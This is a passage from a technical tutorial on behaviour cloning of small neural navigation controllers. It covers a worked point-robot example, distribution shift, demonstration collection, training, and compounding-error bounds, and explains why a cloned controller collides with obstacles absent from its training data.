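# Behaviour cloning of a small neural navigation controller, and why it becomes unsafe when obstacles appear

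## What a cloned navigation controller is

Behaviour cloning builds a robot's controller from recordings. An expert, either a person or an existing program, drives the robot through a task while a computer stores the sensor readings and the expert's commands. Supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers, then produces a neural network that gives nearly the same commands for the same readings. The method dates back to at least the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a road-following network that steered a van after training on a human driver's examples. Its main weakness is that the recordings determine the network's behaviour only in conditions like those they contain, so they don't determine how it responds to an obstacle if none was recorded.

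A point robot starts at (−4, 0) on a flat, empty floor, with distances in metres, and its goal is the origin. The expert drives straight towards the goal at 1 m/s and slows down over the last metre. A small network fitted to recordings of this expert drives the same way and reaches the goal. Someone then puts a disc of radius 0.5 m at (−2, 0.1), almost squarely on the path. The network still commands 1 m/s straight ahead, and the robot hits the disc at x ≈ −2.49, about 1.5 seconds after the start.

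### The parts of the example

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. On the empty floor, that is just the robot's position, p = (x, y). Once the disc arrives, the state also includes the disc's position and size. The *input* is the part of the state that the controller receives. In the example, it is only p, both before and after the disc arrives. The *command* is what the controller sends to the motors, here a velocity u = (u_x, u_y) in metres per second. A *controller*, called a policy in much of the literature, is the function that turns the input into the command.

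The *expert* is a controller too, and in the example it is a single formula:

u = −p / max(1, |p|)

where |p| is the distance to the goal. More than a metre away, the formula gives a speed of exactly 1 m/s. Closer in, the speed equals the remaining distance, so at (−0.5, 0) the command is (0.5, 0). Few real experts are this simple. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists people with a joystick, scripted controllers and previously trained networks.

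A *demonstration* is one recorded run of the expert, stored as a sequence of input and command pairs. If the expert issues ten commands a second, the run from (−4, 0) begins with the input (−4, 0) and the command (1, 0), then the input (−3.9, 0) and the same command. The first thirty pairs all hold this command.

When the network takes over from the expert, it runs in *closed loop*: each command moves the robot, and the new position is the next input. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), stresses the benefit of corrective feedback. If someone nudges the robot sideways, the next input reflects the change and a good controller corrects for it. But the controller can correct only deviations that its inputs capture and its training prepared it to handle. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that feedback helps a robot respond to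 deviations but does not ensure that its demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. The far larger models surveyed in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, also run in closed loop.

Most wheeled robots cannot slide sideways, so they cannot follow an arbitrary velocity command. Engineers usually describe them with the *unicycle model*, in which the state is a position and a heading θ, and the command is a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The position coordinates change at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, and the heading changes at the rate ω. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used this model in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, in an experiment similar to the worked example. Their simulated robot started with both coordinates between −5 and −3 and drove to within 0.2 m of the origin.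 The expert solved a small optimisation problem at each step, and the network that imitated it took only position and heading as inputs. They introduced an obstacle, a disc of radius 0.2 m, only after training.

### What the network computes

A feed-forward network works in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: R(z) = max(0, z). In the notation of Majd and colleagues, hidden layer l computes

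x_l = R(W_l x_(l−1) + b_l)

where the matrix W_l holds the weights and the vector b_l the biases. The last layer leaves out R, so that commands can be negative as well as positive. Training consists of choosing the weights and biases.

One hidden unit is enough to reproduce the demonstration from (−4, 0):

u_x = 1 − max(0, x + 1), u_y = 0

At x = −4 the sum inside the unit is −3, so the unit outputs 0 and the command is 1 m/s. At x = −0.5 the unit outputs 0.5 and the robot slows to 0.5 m/s. At the goal the robot stops. This network agrees with the expert at every point of the recorded run, and nothing in it represents a disc. It is also useless a short way off the line y = 0 because it never commands sideways motion. A controller for a whole region of the floor therefore needs more demonstrations and more units, though not necessarily many more. The network of Majd and colleagues had three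 inputs, two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, and two outputs, for a total of 172 weights and biases.

### Why clone an expert at all

Cloning gains nothing in the worked example, because the expert's formula is as quick to evaluate as any network. It can help when the expert is slow. Many good experts use model predictive control, in which a solver searches at every step for the best sequence of future commands under a model of the robot, the robot carries out the first one, and the search begins again. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) used such an expert for a Furuta pendulum, a rod on a motor-driven rotating arm that has to swing up and balance. The solver took 114 milliseconds on average but 733 in the worst case. Because a controller has to be on time at every step, the worst case limited the expert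 to about 1.4 commands a second. The network trained to imitate this expert, with three hidden layers of 512 units, managed about 95 a second on an ordinary processor and 1,000 on a graphics chip.

The network reached the target about as often as the solver. From 1,000 random starting states in simulation, both controllers succeeded in 91.5% of cases, only the network in 4.2% and only the solver in 4.3%. The network took a median of 1.62 seconds to arrive, against 1.35 for the solver. It also swung up and balanced a physical pendulum. However, this was more than plain cloning, because training repeatedly collected new answers from the expert, gathering over a million data points, and a safety filter checked the network's output.

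Other clones have sacrificed more safety or precision for speed. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, cloned a predictive controller for a simulated nuclear reactor and cut computation 15-fold on average, but a few percent of the runs violated the plant's constraints. Guegan and Teo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning of MPC for 3-DOF Robotic Manipulators*, cloned a controller for a three-jointed robot arm and cut latency threefold. Their clone succeeded 84.98% of the time under relaxed tolerances but was not precise enough under strict ones.

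There are two further reasons to use cloning instead of the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. Santana points out that imitation suits tasks where a reward is hard to design or where trial and error would be unsafe. A navigation robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware has to collide with some obstacles before it learns to avoid them. Cloning avoids these training collisions, but if the expert never comes near an obstacle, its demonstrations don't show how to get round one.

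Small networks are useful when the computer is small. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, ran forty controllers on a 128 MHz microcontroller, each with two hidden layers of between 2 and 32 units. The controllers needed 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory and 10 to 259 microseconds per command, less than 2.6% of the time available. Instead of cloning, the researchers used an evolution strategy, which perturbs the weights at random and moves them towards the perturbations that score best in simulation. But the memory and time a network needs to run do not depend on how its weights were found. There does seem to be a lower limit on size. With two units per layer and no conventional controller to assist the network, the search found no quadrotor controller that passed its safety check.

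Controllers that use vision are harder to fit on small hardware. The microcontrollers on nano-drones cannot run complex image-processing networks in their original form, and *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes an automated way of shrinking one, which halved its memory needs at about the same accuracy. For a ground robot, *Human-Robot Navigation using Event-based Cameras and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a cloned network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units. The network outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, and it was trained to imitate a hand-designed controller that steered by a pedestrian's position in the camera image. Networks of about this size have been common for years. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023)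 cites robotics and control networks ranging from two hidden layers of 50 units to three of 256. Majd and colleagues also worked with a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units, replace a lookup table to save storage.

### Three sources of trouble

A cloned navigation controller can fail for three reasons. Small errors can carry the robot off the demonstrated path, to positions where further errors are more likely. An obstacle can be missing from the inputs, as the disc is when the only input is position. Or an obstacle can change an input that never varied during training.

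Adding a range sensor to the example produces the last of these. The sensor points at the goal and measures the free distance d ahead, up to a maximum of 5 m, and d becomes the network's third input. On an empty floor with no walls in range, d is 5 m in every recorded pair. With the disc in place, d starts at 1.51 m and falls from there, and no demonstration contains such a reading. Demonstrations with obstacles can teach a network how to respond to a low d, but they can't help a network whose inputs are the same with and without the disc, unless the disc always stands in the same place.

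In statistics, *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions in the training data and those at deployment. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that the narrower terms were used inconsistently, with one paper giving two conflicting definitions of covariate shift, and proposed definitions that are still used. Here P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) describes which answers y are right for that input. In *covariate shift* only P(x) changes, and in *concept shift* only P(y | x) does.

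*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with traffic signals that take the number of vehicles in each lane as input. Covariate shift occurs when traffic grows heavier than it was in training, which changes the counts. Concept shift occurs when the same counts lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes than they did in training.

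Drift off the demonstrated path is a covariate shift. At (−3, 0.3) the robot is somewhere the recorded run never went, but the right command is still to head for the goal. Santana uses "covariate shift" specifically for this case, where the controller's own commands cause the shift.

When position is the only input, the disc produces a concept shift. Until impact, the robot passes through the same positions as in the demonstration, so P(x) has not changed. At (−2.6, 0) the recorded command is (1, 0), which is wrong now that the edge of the disc is 11 cm ahead. "Wrong" here means different from what a competent expert would do about the disc, since the recorded expert has no rule for obstacles and would have hit it too.

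The range sensor is harder to classify. The inputs have clearly changed, which suggests covariate shift, but covariate shift also requires the right command for each input to stay the same, and the training data contain no command for d = 0.11. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this is a flaw in the usual definition. Where deployment inputs fall outside the training data, the training P(y | x) can take any value without contradicting the data, so the size of the concept shift is arbitrary. Strictly, the position (−3, 0.3) has the same problem, but the expert's formula still gives a sensible command there. The formula cannot determine the right command for d = 0.11 because it does not include d.

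Chen and Xia avoid this difficulty by pairing deployment inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing the correct answers within each pair. In the example, this would match the robot at (−2.6, 0) with d = 0.11 to the robot at about the same place with d = 5. The correct command is to turn aside or stop when d = 0.11 and to continue at 1 m/s when d = 5, so by this measure the range-sensor case includes a concept shift as well as a covariate shift.

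## Recording demonstrations and fitting the network

Most of the decisions in cloning a controller come before training. Someone has to choose an expert, decide which measurements the network will receive, and record runs that cover the places where the robot may end up. Fitting the network can be quick. *CeDR-Nav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a navigation network with two hidden layers of 256 units in about 12 seconds on one graphics card.

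### The expert

A person with a joystick is often the easiest expert to arrange. Selvaraj, Mitrevski and Houben (2025), in *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?*, drove a wheeled robot through a university hallway 19 times, about 3 m each time, steering round stationary obstacles. A clone picks up the driver's habits. These drivers drove slowly to get clean data, and the trained networks were slow too. In a straight-line test, the network that used a laser scanner took 90 seconds on average to reach its goal, while a conventional planner took 65. Santana notes that people also overshoot turns, hesitate and steer jerkily, and that even a perfect imitation reproduces these faults.

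An algorithm is more consistent, and in simulation it can run unattended. Wang and colleagues ran an existing navigation controller in a simulated cluttered room, 10 m by 10 m, until they had 12,047 successful runs, or about 2.1 million pairs. They discarded the failures, which is common practice. The small pedestrian-following network in *Human-Robot Navigation using Event-based Cameras and Reinforcement Learning*, for example, also learned only from its expert's successful runs. Discarding failures keeps bad commands out of the data, but it also removes the situations the expert handled worst.

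Predictive controllers are slow because they solve an optimisation problem at every step, but speed matters little during recording. They can also supply a command for any state, including states they would never reach themselves. A person can't easily supply such commands afterwards. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ratatouille* that driving is fluid and that it is hard to give a good command for one isolated moment.

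Han and colleagues combined the two kinds of expert. A predictive controller drove a robot along a set path across a university campus, and a person took over when pedestrians made it necessary. They recorded 11 hours, or about 400,000 steps, and favoured the busy periods between classes. Even so, the controller was driving the robot along its path in 73% of the data.

### The inputs

The choice of inputs determines what the network can generalise over. In the worked example the input is absolute position, so the network can learn to drive from anywhere on the floor, but only to one goal. If someone moves the goal to (3, 0), the network still drives to the origin, because its input does not include the goal's position.

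Using the vector from the robot to the goal, g = goal − p, removes this limitation. The expert's formula becomes u = g / max(1, |g|), and a run from (−4, 0) to the origin produces the same pairs as a run from (−1, 0) to (3, 0). The network can therefore steer the robot to any goal whose distance and direction are within the range of the training data. For a unicycle robot, engineers usually give the goal as a distance and a bearing relative to the robot's heading, which also lets the network generalise across headings.

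Goal-relative inputs also allow each recording to provide more training examples. For each recorded moment, Selvaraj and colleagues took several points between 0.2 m and 3 m further along the same run and treated each as the goal, which is valid because the driver did go on to reach those points. Their final data set had 432,516 frames. Recording that many at their rate of ten frames a second would take twelve hours, far longer than 19 short drives, so most of the frames are presumably repeats of the same moments with different goals or altered camera images.

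Range readings give a network information about walls and obstacles, which absolute and goal-relative positions do not. The readings depend on the surfaces around the robot, not on which building it is in, so the network can generalise across layouts. Wang and colleagues used a laser scan, the distance and bearing to the goal, and the robot's current velocities as inputs. All their demonstrations came from one room, and they rescaled them to suit robots of five other sizes. In two cluttered layouts absent from the training data, the networks reached the goal in 93.0% and 96.8% of runs. On 300 maps from the public BARN benchmark, the success rate was 86.3% and the collision rate 3%. However, the demonstrations included many obstacles, so these results don't show that a range sensor helps a network trained on an empty floor.

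A network can also make little use of a useful input. The first version of ALVINN had a laser range finder as well as a camera. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau replaced the live range image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, and the van drove just as well on a clear road. Selvaraj and colleagues noticed that when their network represented the goal with as many numbers as the sensor readings, the robot seemed to head for the goal and largely ignore its sensors. They reduced the goal to 16 numbers, compared with 32 for each sensor. Han and colleagues reduced the path from 128 numbers to 16 for much the same reason, and measured a modest improvement.

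### Covering the floor

The single demonstration from (−4, 0) covers only the line y = 0. The obvious remedy is to record demonstrations from many starting points, such as 100 random points with both coordinates between −5 and 5.

The pairs are still very unevenly spread. The expert slows down near the goal, but the recorder saves ten pairs a second regardless of speed. On the run from (−4, 0), the robot takes about 3 seconds to cover the first 3 m and another 3 seconds to get from 1 m away to 5 cm away, so about half of the pairs come from the last metre. All the runs also converge on the goal. The ring between 4 m and 5 m from the goal has nine times the area of the disc within 1 m of it, but a run that crosses the ring leaves ten pairs there, compared with about thirty in the disc. The data are therefore at least 27 times as dense in the disc. The imbalance gets worse if the robot waits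 at the goal with the recorder on. Selvaraj and colleagues deleted long stationary stretches for a similar reason.

Another remedy is to disturb the robot during recording. For example, if a random push moves it to (−3, 0.3), the expert's formula gives the command (0.995, −0.100), and the recorder stores that position and command as a pair. The network then has an example of steering back. The recorder should store the command the expert intended, because a disturbed command would teach the network to make the same random errors.

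*Investigating Neural Network Architectures, Techniques, and Datasets for Autonomous Navigation in Simulation* (2021), by Chang, Marchese and colleagues, shows how much off-path examples can matter. They trained image networks to choose between turning left, turning right and going forward in simulated mazes, where arrows on the walls marked the correct turns. A person recorded one data set by driving through 20 mazes three times each. A program recorded another by computing the correct action at each step and then randomly disturbing the robot's position and heading. The sets were of similar size, at 92,324 and 113,702 images. The researchers then tested 24 network designs, with and without pretraining, on new mazes. Networks trained on the hand-driven data got 10% to 37% of the way through on average, depending on the design, while those trained on the disturbed runs got 64% to 98% of the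 way. The researchers attribute the gap to the missing off-path examples in the hand-driven data, although some of it could also come from the difference between a person's commands and a program's.

One can also make extra pairs from existing ones. This is harder than in image recognition, where a shifted photograph keeps its label, because a shifted robot usually needs a different command. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by mirroring each scene from left to right and reversing the sign of the turning rate, which doubled the data without any new commands from the expert. Together with several changes to the network and its training, mirroring raised the success rate in simulation from 27.8% to 98.1%, and it was among the three changes that mattered most.

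In the worked example, mirroring the run from (−4, 0) about the x-axis gives the same run. Rotation is more useful. Rotating the first pair by 90° about the goal gives the position (0, −4) and the command (0, 1), which is what the expert would do there. Copies of this one run at many angles would cover the whole disc within 4 m of the goal, but every copy would still show an empty floor.

### ALVINN's shifted roads

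Pomerleau trained the 1989 version of ALVINN entirely on simulated images. He generated 1,200 scenes with the road in many positions and orientations, and labelled each with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 m ahead. After 40 passes through the data, the network's output was within two steps of the correct curve (out of 45) in about 90% of new simulated scenes. It drove the real van along a 400 m wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already warned in the 1989 paper that training on a human driver would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as good driving.

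Pomerleau soon switched to human drivers and faced this problem. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from the edge. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes his solution, which was to create the missing views in software. The software made 14 more images from each camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 m. It moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones to keep the perspective right.

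Each new image needed a new steering direction. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), gives the rule for a closely related version, which used random shifts of up to 1.25 m and rotations of up to 6°. The corrected command steers the van to the point that the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. On a straight road, a van that is a distance e to one side and aims for a point L ahead has to follow an arc of radius

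r = (L² + e²) / (2e)

If L is 7 m, as in the 1989 labels, a shift of 0.25 m requires a gentle arc with a radius of 98 m, and a shift of 1.75 m requires a tighter arc with a radius of about 15 m.

Long straight stretches also made the network lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 images and replaced 15 of them at a time. In the 1991 version, he replaced the ten images with the lowest error, which the network had already learned, and five others at random. About 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, were enough to train a network with only five hidden units, which could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

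The shifted images covered new positions on the road, but not every feature of the surroundings. One network learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, when the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau found that the network relied heavily on the ditch. For obstacles, he trained a separate network on range images, with examples of swerving to avoid them that shifting pictures of a clear road could not have produced. A simple rule gave this network control whenever it commanded a sharp turn.

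### The loss and one training step

Once the recordings are ready, the first step is to flatten them into one long list of M pairs, ignoring which run each pair came from. Training then looks for weights that make the network's commands close to the expert's. Let w stand for all the weights and biases together, and f(p; w) for the network's command at position p. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error:

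L(w) = (1/M) Σ |f(p_j; w) − u_j|²

where the sum runs over all the pairs (p_j, u_j). This is called the loss. *Gradient descent* reduces it by calculating how it changes with each weight and moving all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − α ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, the list of those rates of change, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of pairs, because computing the gradient over all the pairs would be slow. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole data set.

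The one-unit network from the previous section is small enough to do this by hand. Write its forward command as

u_x = c + v max(0, x + b)

The correct values are c = 1, v = −1 and b = 1. Suppose v and b are already correct but c is still 0.8, and the batch contains two pairs. At x = −4 the network outputs 0.8 and the expert commanded 1. At x = −0.5 the network outputs 0.3 and the expert commanded 0.5. Both errors are −0.2, so the loss is 0.04. The gradient is −0.4 for c, −0.1 for v and 0.2 for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are c = 0.84, v = −0.99 and b = 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.022.

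The step moved v and b away from their correct values because, at that point, moving them that way also reduced the error. Later steps bring them back. The pair at x = −4 had no effect on v and b because the hidden unit outputs zero there, so small changes in them do not change the command. The loss measures only the distance between two commands and contains no term for collisions.

Squared error can produce a bad command when the expert has several good options. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left, turning at 1 rad/s, and half pass it on the right, turning at −1 rad/s. The single command with the lowest mean squared error is their average, 0, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle. To handle conflicting commands, Wang and colleagues used a network that outputs a weighted mixture of five candidates. Han and colleagues used one that first selects left, straight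 or right, and then an exact turning rate. The expert in the worked example gives only one command for each position, so plain squared error is adequate there.

### Scaling the numbers

Inputs come in different units, and training works better when they are of similar size. The gradient for a weight in the first layer is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If a range reading is 5,000 mm and a heading is 1.5 radians, the weights on the range reading get gradients more than 3,000 times as large, and no single learning rate suits both. The standard remedy is to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation:

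x′ = (x − m) / s

Selvaraj and colleagues did this for their laser scans and goals. The values of m and s should come from the training runs alone, and the robot has to use the same values when it drives.

When a laser beam returned no valid measurement, Selvaraj and colleagues replaced it with a high number that stood for infinity. The choice of number affects the scaling. If a beam reads 2 m in 90% of the data and is replaced by a placeholder of 100 m in the rest, its standard deviation is about 29 m, and after scaling, the difference between an obstacle at 1 m and one at 2 m is only 0.03. Using the sensor's maximum range as the placeholder avoids much of this shrinkage.

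An input that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero. The range reading is one such input when the floor is empty, because it is always 5 m. How the software handles this case can matter once an obstacle appears.

Scaling the commands also helps, because the loss adds up errors in different units. Wang and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on a robot that could drive at up to 0.5 m/s and turn at up to π/2 rad/s. An unscaled loss counts an error of 0.1 equally in both commands, although it is 20% of the maximum driving speed and only 6% of the maximum turning rate. The researchers divided each command by its limit before training and reversed the scaling afterwards.

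### Held-out runs and early stopping

A network with enough weights can fit its training data closely without learning a rule that works elsewhere. To detect this, developers keep some data out of training and measure the network's error on it. Picking individual pairs at random makes this test too easy, because a network could do well by memorising neighbouring pairs. In the worked example, successive pairs on the cruising part of a run are 10 cm apart and hold the same command. If a random 10% of pairs are held out, 99% of those in the middle of a run still have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

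The solution is to hold out whole runs, along with every copy made from them. This matters especially when a data set contains many versions of the same moment. Selvaraj and colleagues describe their split in frames, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. If they assigned frames individually, near-duplicates ended up in both the training and validation sets, and their validation error is too low.

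*Early stopping* uses held-out validation runs to decide when to end training. The developer measures the error on these runs after each epoch and stops when it has not improved for some number of epochs. The weights from the best epoch become the controller. That epoch may look best partly by chance, so a fair final measure of error needs a third group of runs that played no part in the choice. Selvaraj and colleagues instead trained for a fixed 200 epochs, and Wang and colleagues for a fixed 150,000 steps, or roughly 50 epochs.

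### A complete recipe

Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, give every main ingredient for a task close to the worked example. A simulated unicycle robot drives to a fixed goal past three circular obstacles. Its state consists of position, heading and speed, and its commands are a turning rate and an acceleration. The paper is mainly about safety layers added to a network, but it also tests a plain cloned network as a baseline, and the recipe for that one is as follows:

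- **Data:** 184 training runs with 66,420 pairs, and 24 held-out runs with 8,790 pairs. Each run lasts about 360 steps.
- **Inputs:** five numbers that describe the robot's state and the goal.
- **Network:** hidden layers of 128, 32 and 32 ReLU units, and two outputs.
- **Training:** mean squared error and a learning rate of 0.001, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The paper reports 20 epochs, taking about a minute, for its own larger versions.

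Each layer has one weight for every connection and one bias for every unit:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 128 | 640 | 128 | 768 |
| 128 → 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 4,128 |
| 32 → 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| 32 → 2 | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Whole network | 5,824 | 194 | 6,018 |

Each pair contains two commands, so the training set has about 22 recorded command values per parameter. This ratio overstates the amount of information because neighbouring pairs are so alike.

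The expert already avoids obstacles. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem with one constraint per obstacle, based on the function

b = (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² − R²

where (x₀, y₀) is the obstacle's centre and R its radius. This is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside, and the constraint limits how the robot may approach zero. The recordings therefore include the turns and changes of speed that take the robot round each disc.

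Suppose someone removes the three constraints and runs the same expert again from the same 184 starting points. The new file would have the same five inputs and two commands, and the same training program would still run on it. The error might even be lower, because driving directly to a goal is a simpler function to fit. But the detours would be gone, along with the positions beside the obstacles that the robot passed through on the way. Where a direct route crossed an obstacle's location, the file would instead contain examples of driving through it. The demonstration from (−4, 0) in the worked example has nine of these, from x = −2.4 to x = −1.6, each pairing a position inside the disc added later with a command of 1 m/s straight ahead.

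The plain network was unsafe even when trained on the better expert's demonstrations. Wong and colleagues ran the network 100 times from the held-out starting points, with random noise added, and its lowest safety margin was −81. A negative margin means the robot was inside an obstacle. The noise makes this a harder test than repeating the demonstrations, but versions with the paper's safety layer kept the margin at or above zero under the same conditions. The plain network's inputs also don't include the obstacles, so it could not respond if someone moved them.

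A demonstration set can also include some kinds of obstacle but lack others. The drivers in the hallway study steered round stationary objects but never round a moving person. When someone walked across the robot's path, the network with only a laser scanner reached the goal in two of five trials and hit the person in the other three. The networks that used a camera, with or without the laser, hit the person every time. A conventional planner avoided the collision. The researchers suggest that the missing demonstrations are one likely reason for the collisions, though hardware delays may have contributed. Five trials per network is also a small sample.

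### What a low held-out error shows

The loss is an average over states that the expert visited, and the held-out error is the same average over different runs by the same expert. A low held-out error means that the network agrees with the expert on states like those, which it must do to have learned the task. But the held-out error does not measure how the network behaves in states that only its own mistakes would lead to, or in conditions that no run included.

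In the maze experiments, networks with similar accuracy on held-out images differed widely in how far they drove. Nearly all the networks trained on hand-driven data chose the recorded action in 90% to 92% of held-out images. Those trained on disturbed runs mostly scored between 90% and 93%, but got much further through the mazes. Networks trained on a third data set, with camera positions scattered at random around the correct path, usually scored above 98%, yet some of them completed little more than half of a maze on average. When Chang and colleagues changed the pattern on the walls, four of their best networks completed only about 15% of a maze. Part of the solution is to collect more data interactively after the first round of training, by asking the expert for commands in the places where the network itself drives.

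An average can also hide rare but serious errors. Han and colleagues observe that their data contains so much plain path-following that a network could get a fairly low loss while ignoring people. Suppose that the expert stops for an obstacle in 1% of pairs, and that the network drives on at 1 m/s in those pairs but matches the expert in all the others. Its mean squared error is 0.01, the same as that of a network whose speed is wrong by a harmless 0.1 m/s everywhere. In the worked example, none of the data includes the obstacle. The one-unit network has no error on a held-out run from (−3.5, 0), but it also hits the disc from that start when the disc is in place.

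## Driving without obstacles: how small errors grow

With the disc removed, the floor is the same as it was during recording. A network with a low held-out error can still leave the path, because its commands can take the robot to positions that don't appear in the expert's runs.

Suppose three networks control the forward speed perfectly, but on the line y = 0, where the expert commands no sideways motion, each commands 0.1 m/s to the left. Each has a mean squared error of 0.01 on a held-out run from (−3.5, 0). They differ only off the line, where the held-out run never goes. The table gives the position each network reaches 3 seconds after starting at (−4, 0), with ten commands a second.

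| Sideways command u_y (m/s) | Response to an offset y | Offset after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 − y/\|p\| | steers back, as the expert does | 14 cm |
| 0.1 | none | 30 cm |
| 0.1 + 0.5y | steers further away | 66 cm |

If every demonstration ran along y = 0, a network that steers the robot further from that line can fit the data as well as one that steers it back. Because y is always zero in training, gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on y. They keep their random starting values, which may steer the robot toward the line or away from it.

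### A simple model of drift

Let e(t) be the robot's deviation from the expert's path after t steps. At each step the robot keeps some multiple L of its old deviation, and the network's latest error adds a new deviation ε:

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε

If the error starts at zero, this gives e(t) = ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)), which equals εt if L = 1 and ε(L^t − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. At ten commands a second, a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s corresponds to ε = 1 cm.

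| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 cm | 18 cm | just under 20 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 13 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |

For L = 0.95 the deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 20 cm, however long the run.

Physically, L is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later. To measure it in simulation, one can start two robots 1 cm apart, let the same controller drive both for one step, and divide the new gap by the old one. At a distance of r metres from the goal, with r at least 1, the expert reduces a small sideways offset to 1 − 0.1/r times its size, so L is 0.975 at 4 m, 0.95 at 2 m and 0.9 at 1 m. For an offset along the path, L is 1 until the last metre, because both robots drive at 1 m/s and the gap stays the same.

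The network with the term 0.5y has L = 1.05. Two metres from the goal, the expert's sideways command is −0.5y, so the network's error grows by 1 m/s for every metre the robot is off the line. Over a tenth of a second, this adds 0.1 to the expert's L of 0.95. A clone can therefore amplify deviations that its expert corrects well.

The model can overestimate the deviation because it assumes that every new error pushes the same way. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go left or right, the typical deviation after 100 steps with L = 1 would be 10 cm instead of 1 m. However, a deterministic network makes the same error whenever it gets the same input, and it usually makes similar errors at neighbouring positions, so its errors often accumulate. The model can also underestimate the deviation because it keeps L and ε constant, while both may increase as the robot moves away from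 the demonstrations.

### Counting wrong commands

The best-known analysis of compounding error treats each command as either right or wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for a cloned controller's mistakes can grow with the square of the run length.

Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let q be the probability that the network's command differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's runs. (Most papers call this probability ε, but here ε is already the distance defined above.) Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot is more than half a metre off its path and 0 otherwise.

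Until its first wrong command, the network visits the same states as the expert. The chance that the first wrong command comes at step t is therefore no more than the network's error rate at step t of the expert's runs. Added over all the steps, these rates come to Tq. After the first wrong command, the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound on the expected total cost J:

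J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²q

If q is 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. The bound assumes that the environment has not changed, that the cost of each step is limited, and that q includes every mismatch with the expert. It assumes nothing about the robot's ability to recover, so it allows for the maximum cost at every step after a single mistake.

In some problems, errors do compound this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose the program errs 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous output instead, the formula for this example gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, compared with 0.1 and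 0.2 if errors did not compound.

Recovery slows this growth. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTq on the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the worked example u is small, because the expert heads for the goal from wherever it is. However, q in this bound is the error rate on the network's own runs, which the held-out error does not measure. DAgger is designed to reduce that rate by collecting further demonstrations after training.

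### Counting runs that go wrong

A later result seems to contradict the quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that longer runs need not make cloning any worse if training minimises the log loss, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. For a network that gives a probability for each possible command, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's command. Added up over a run, it measures how probable the expert's entire run is under the network, so a low total limits how often a run goes wrong at any point.

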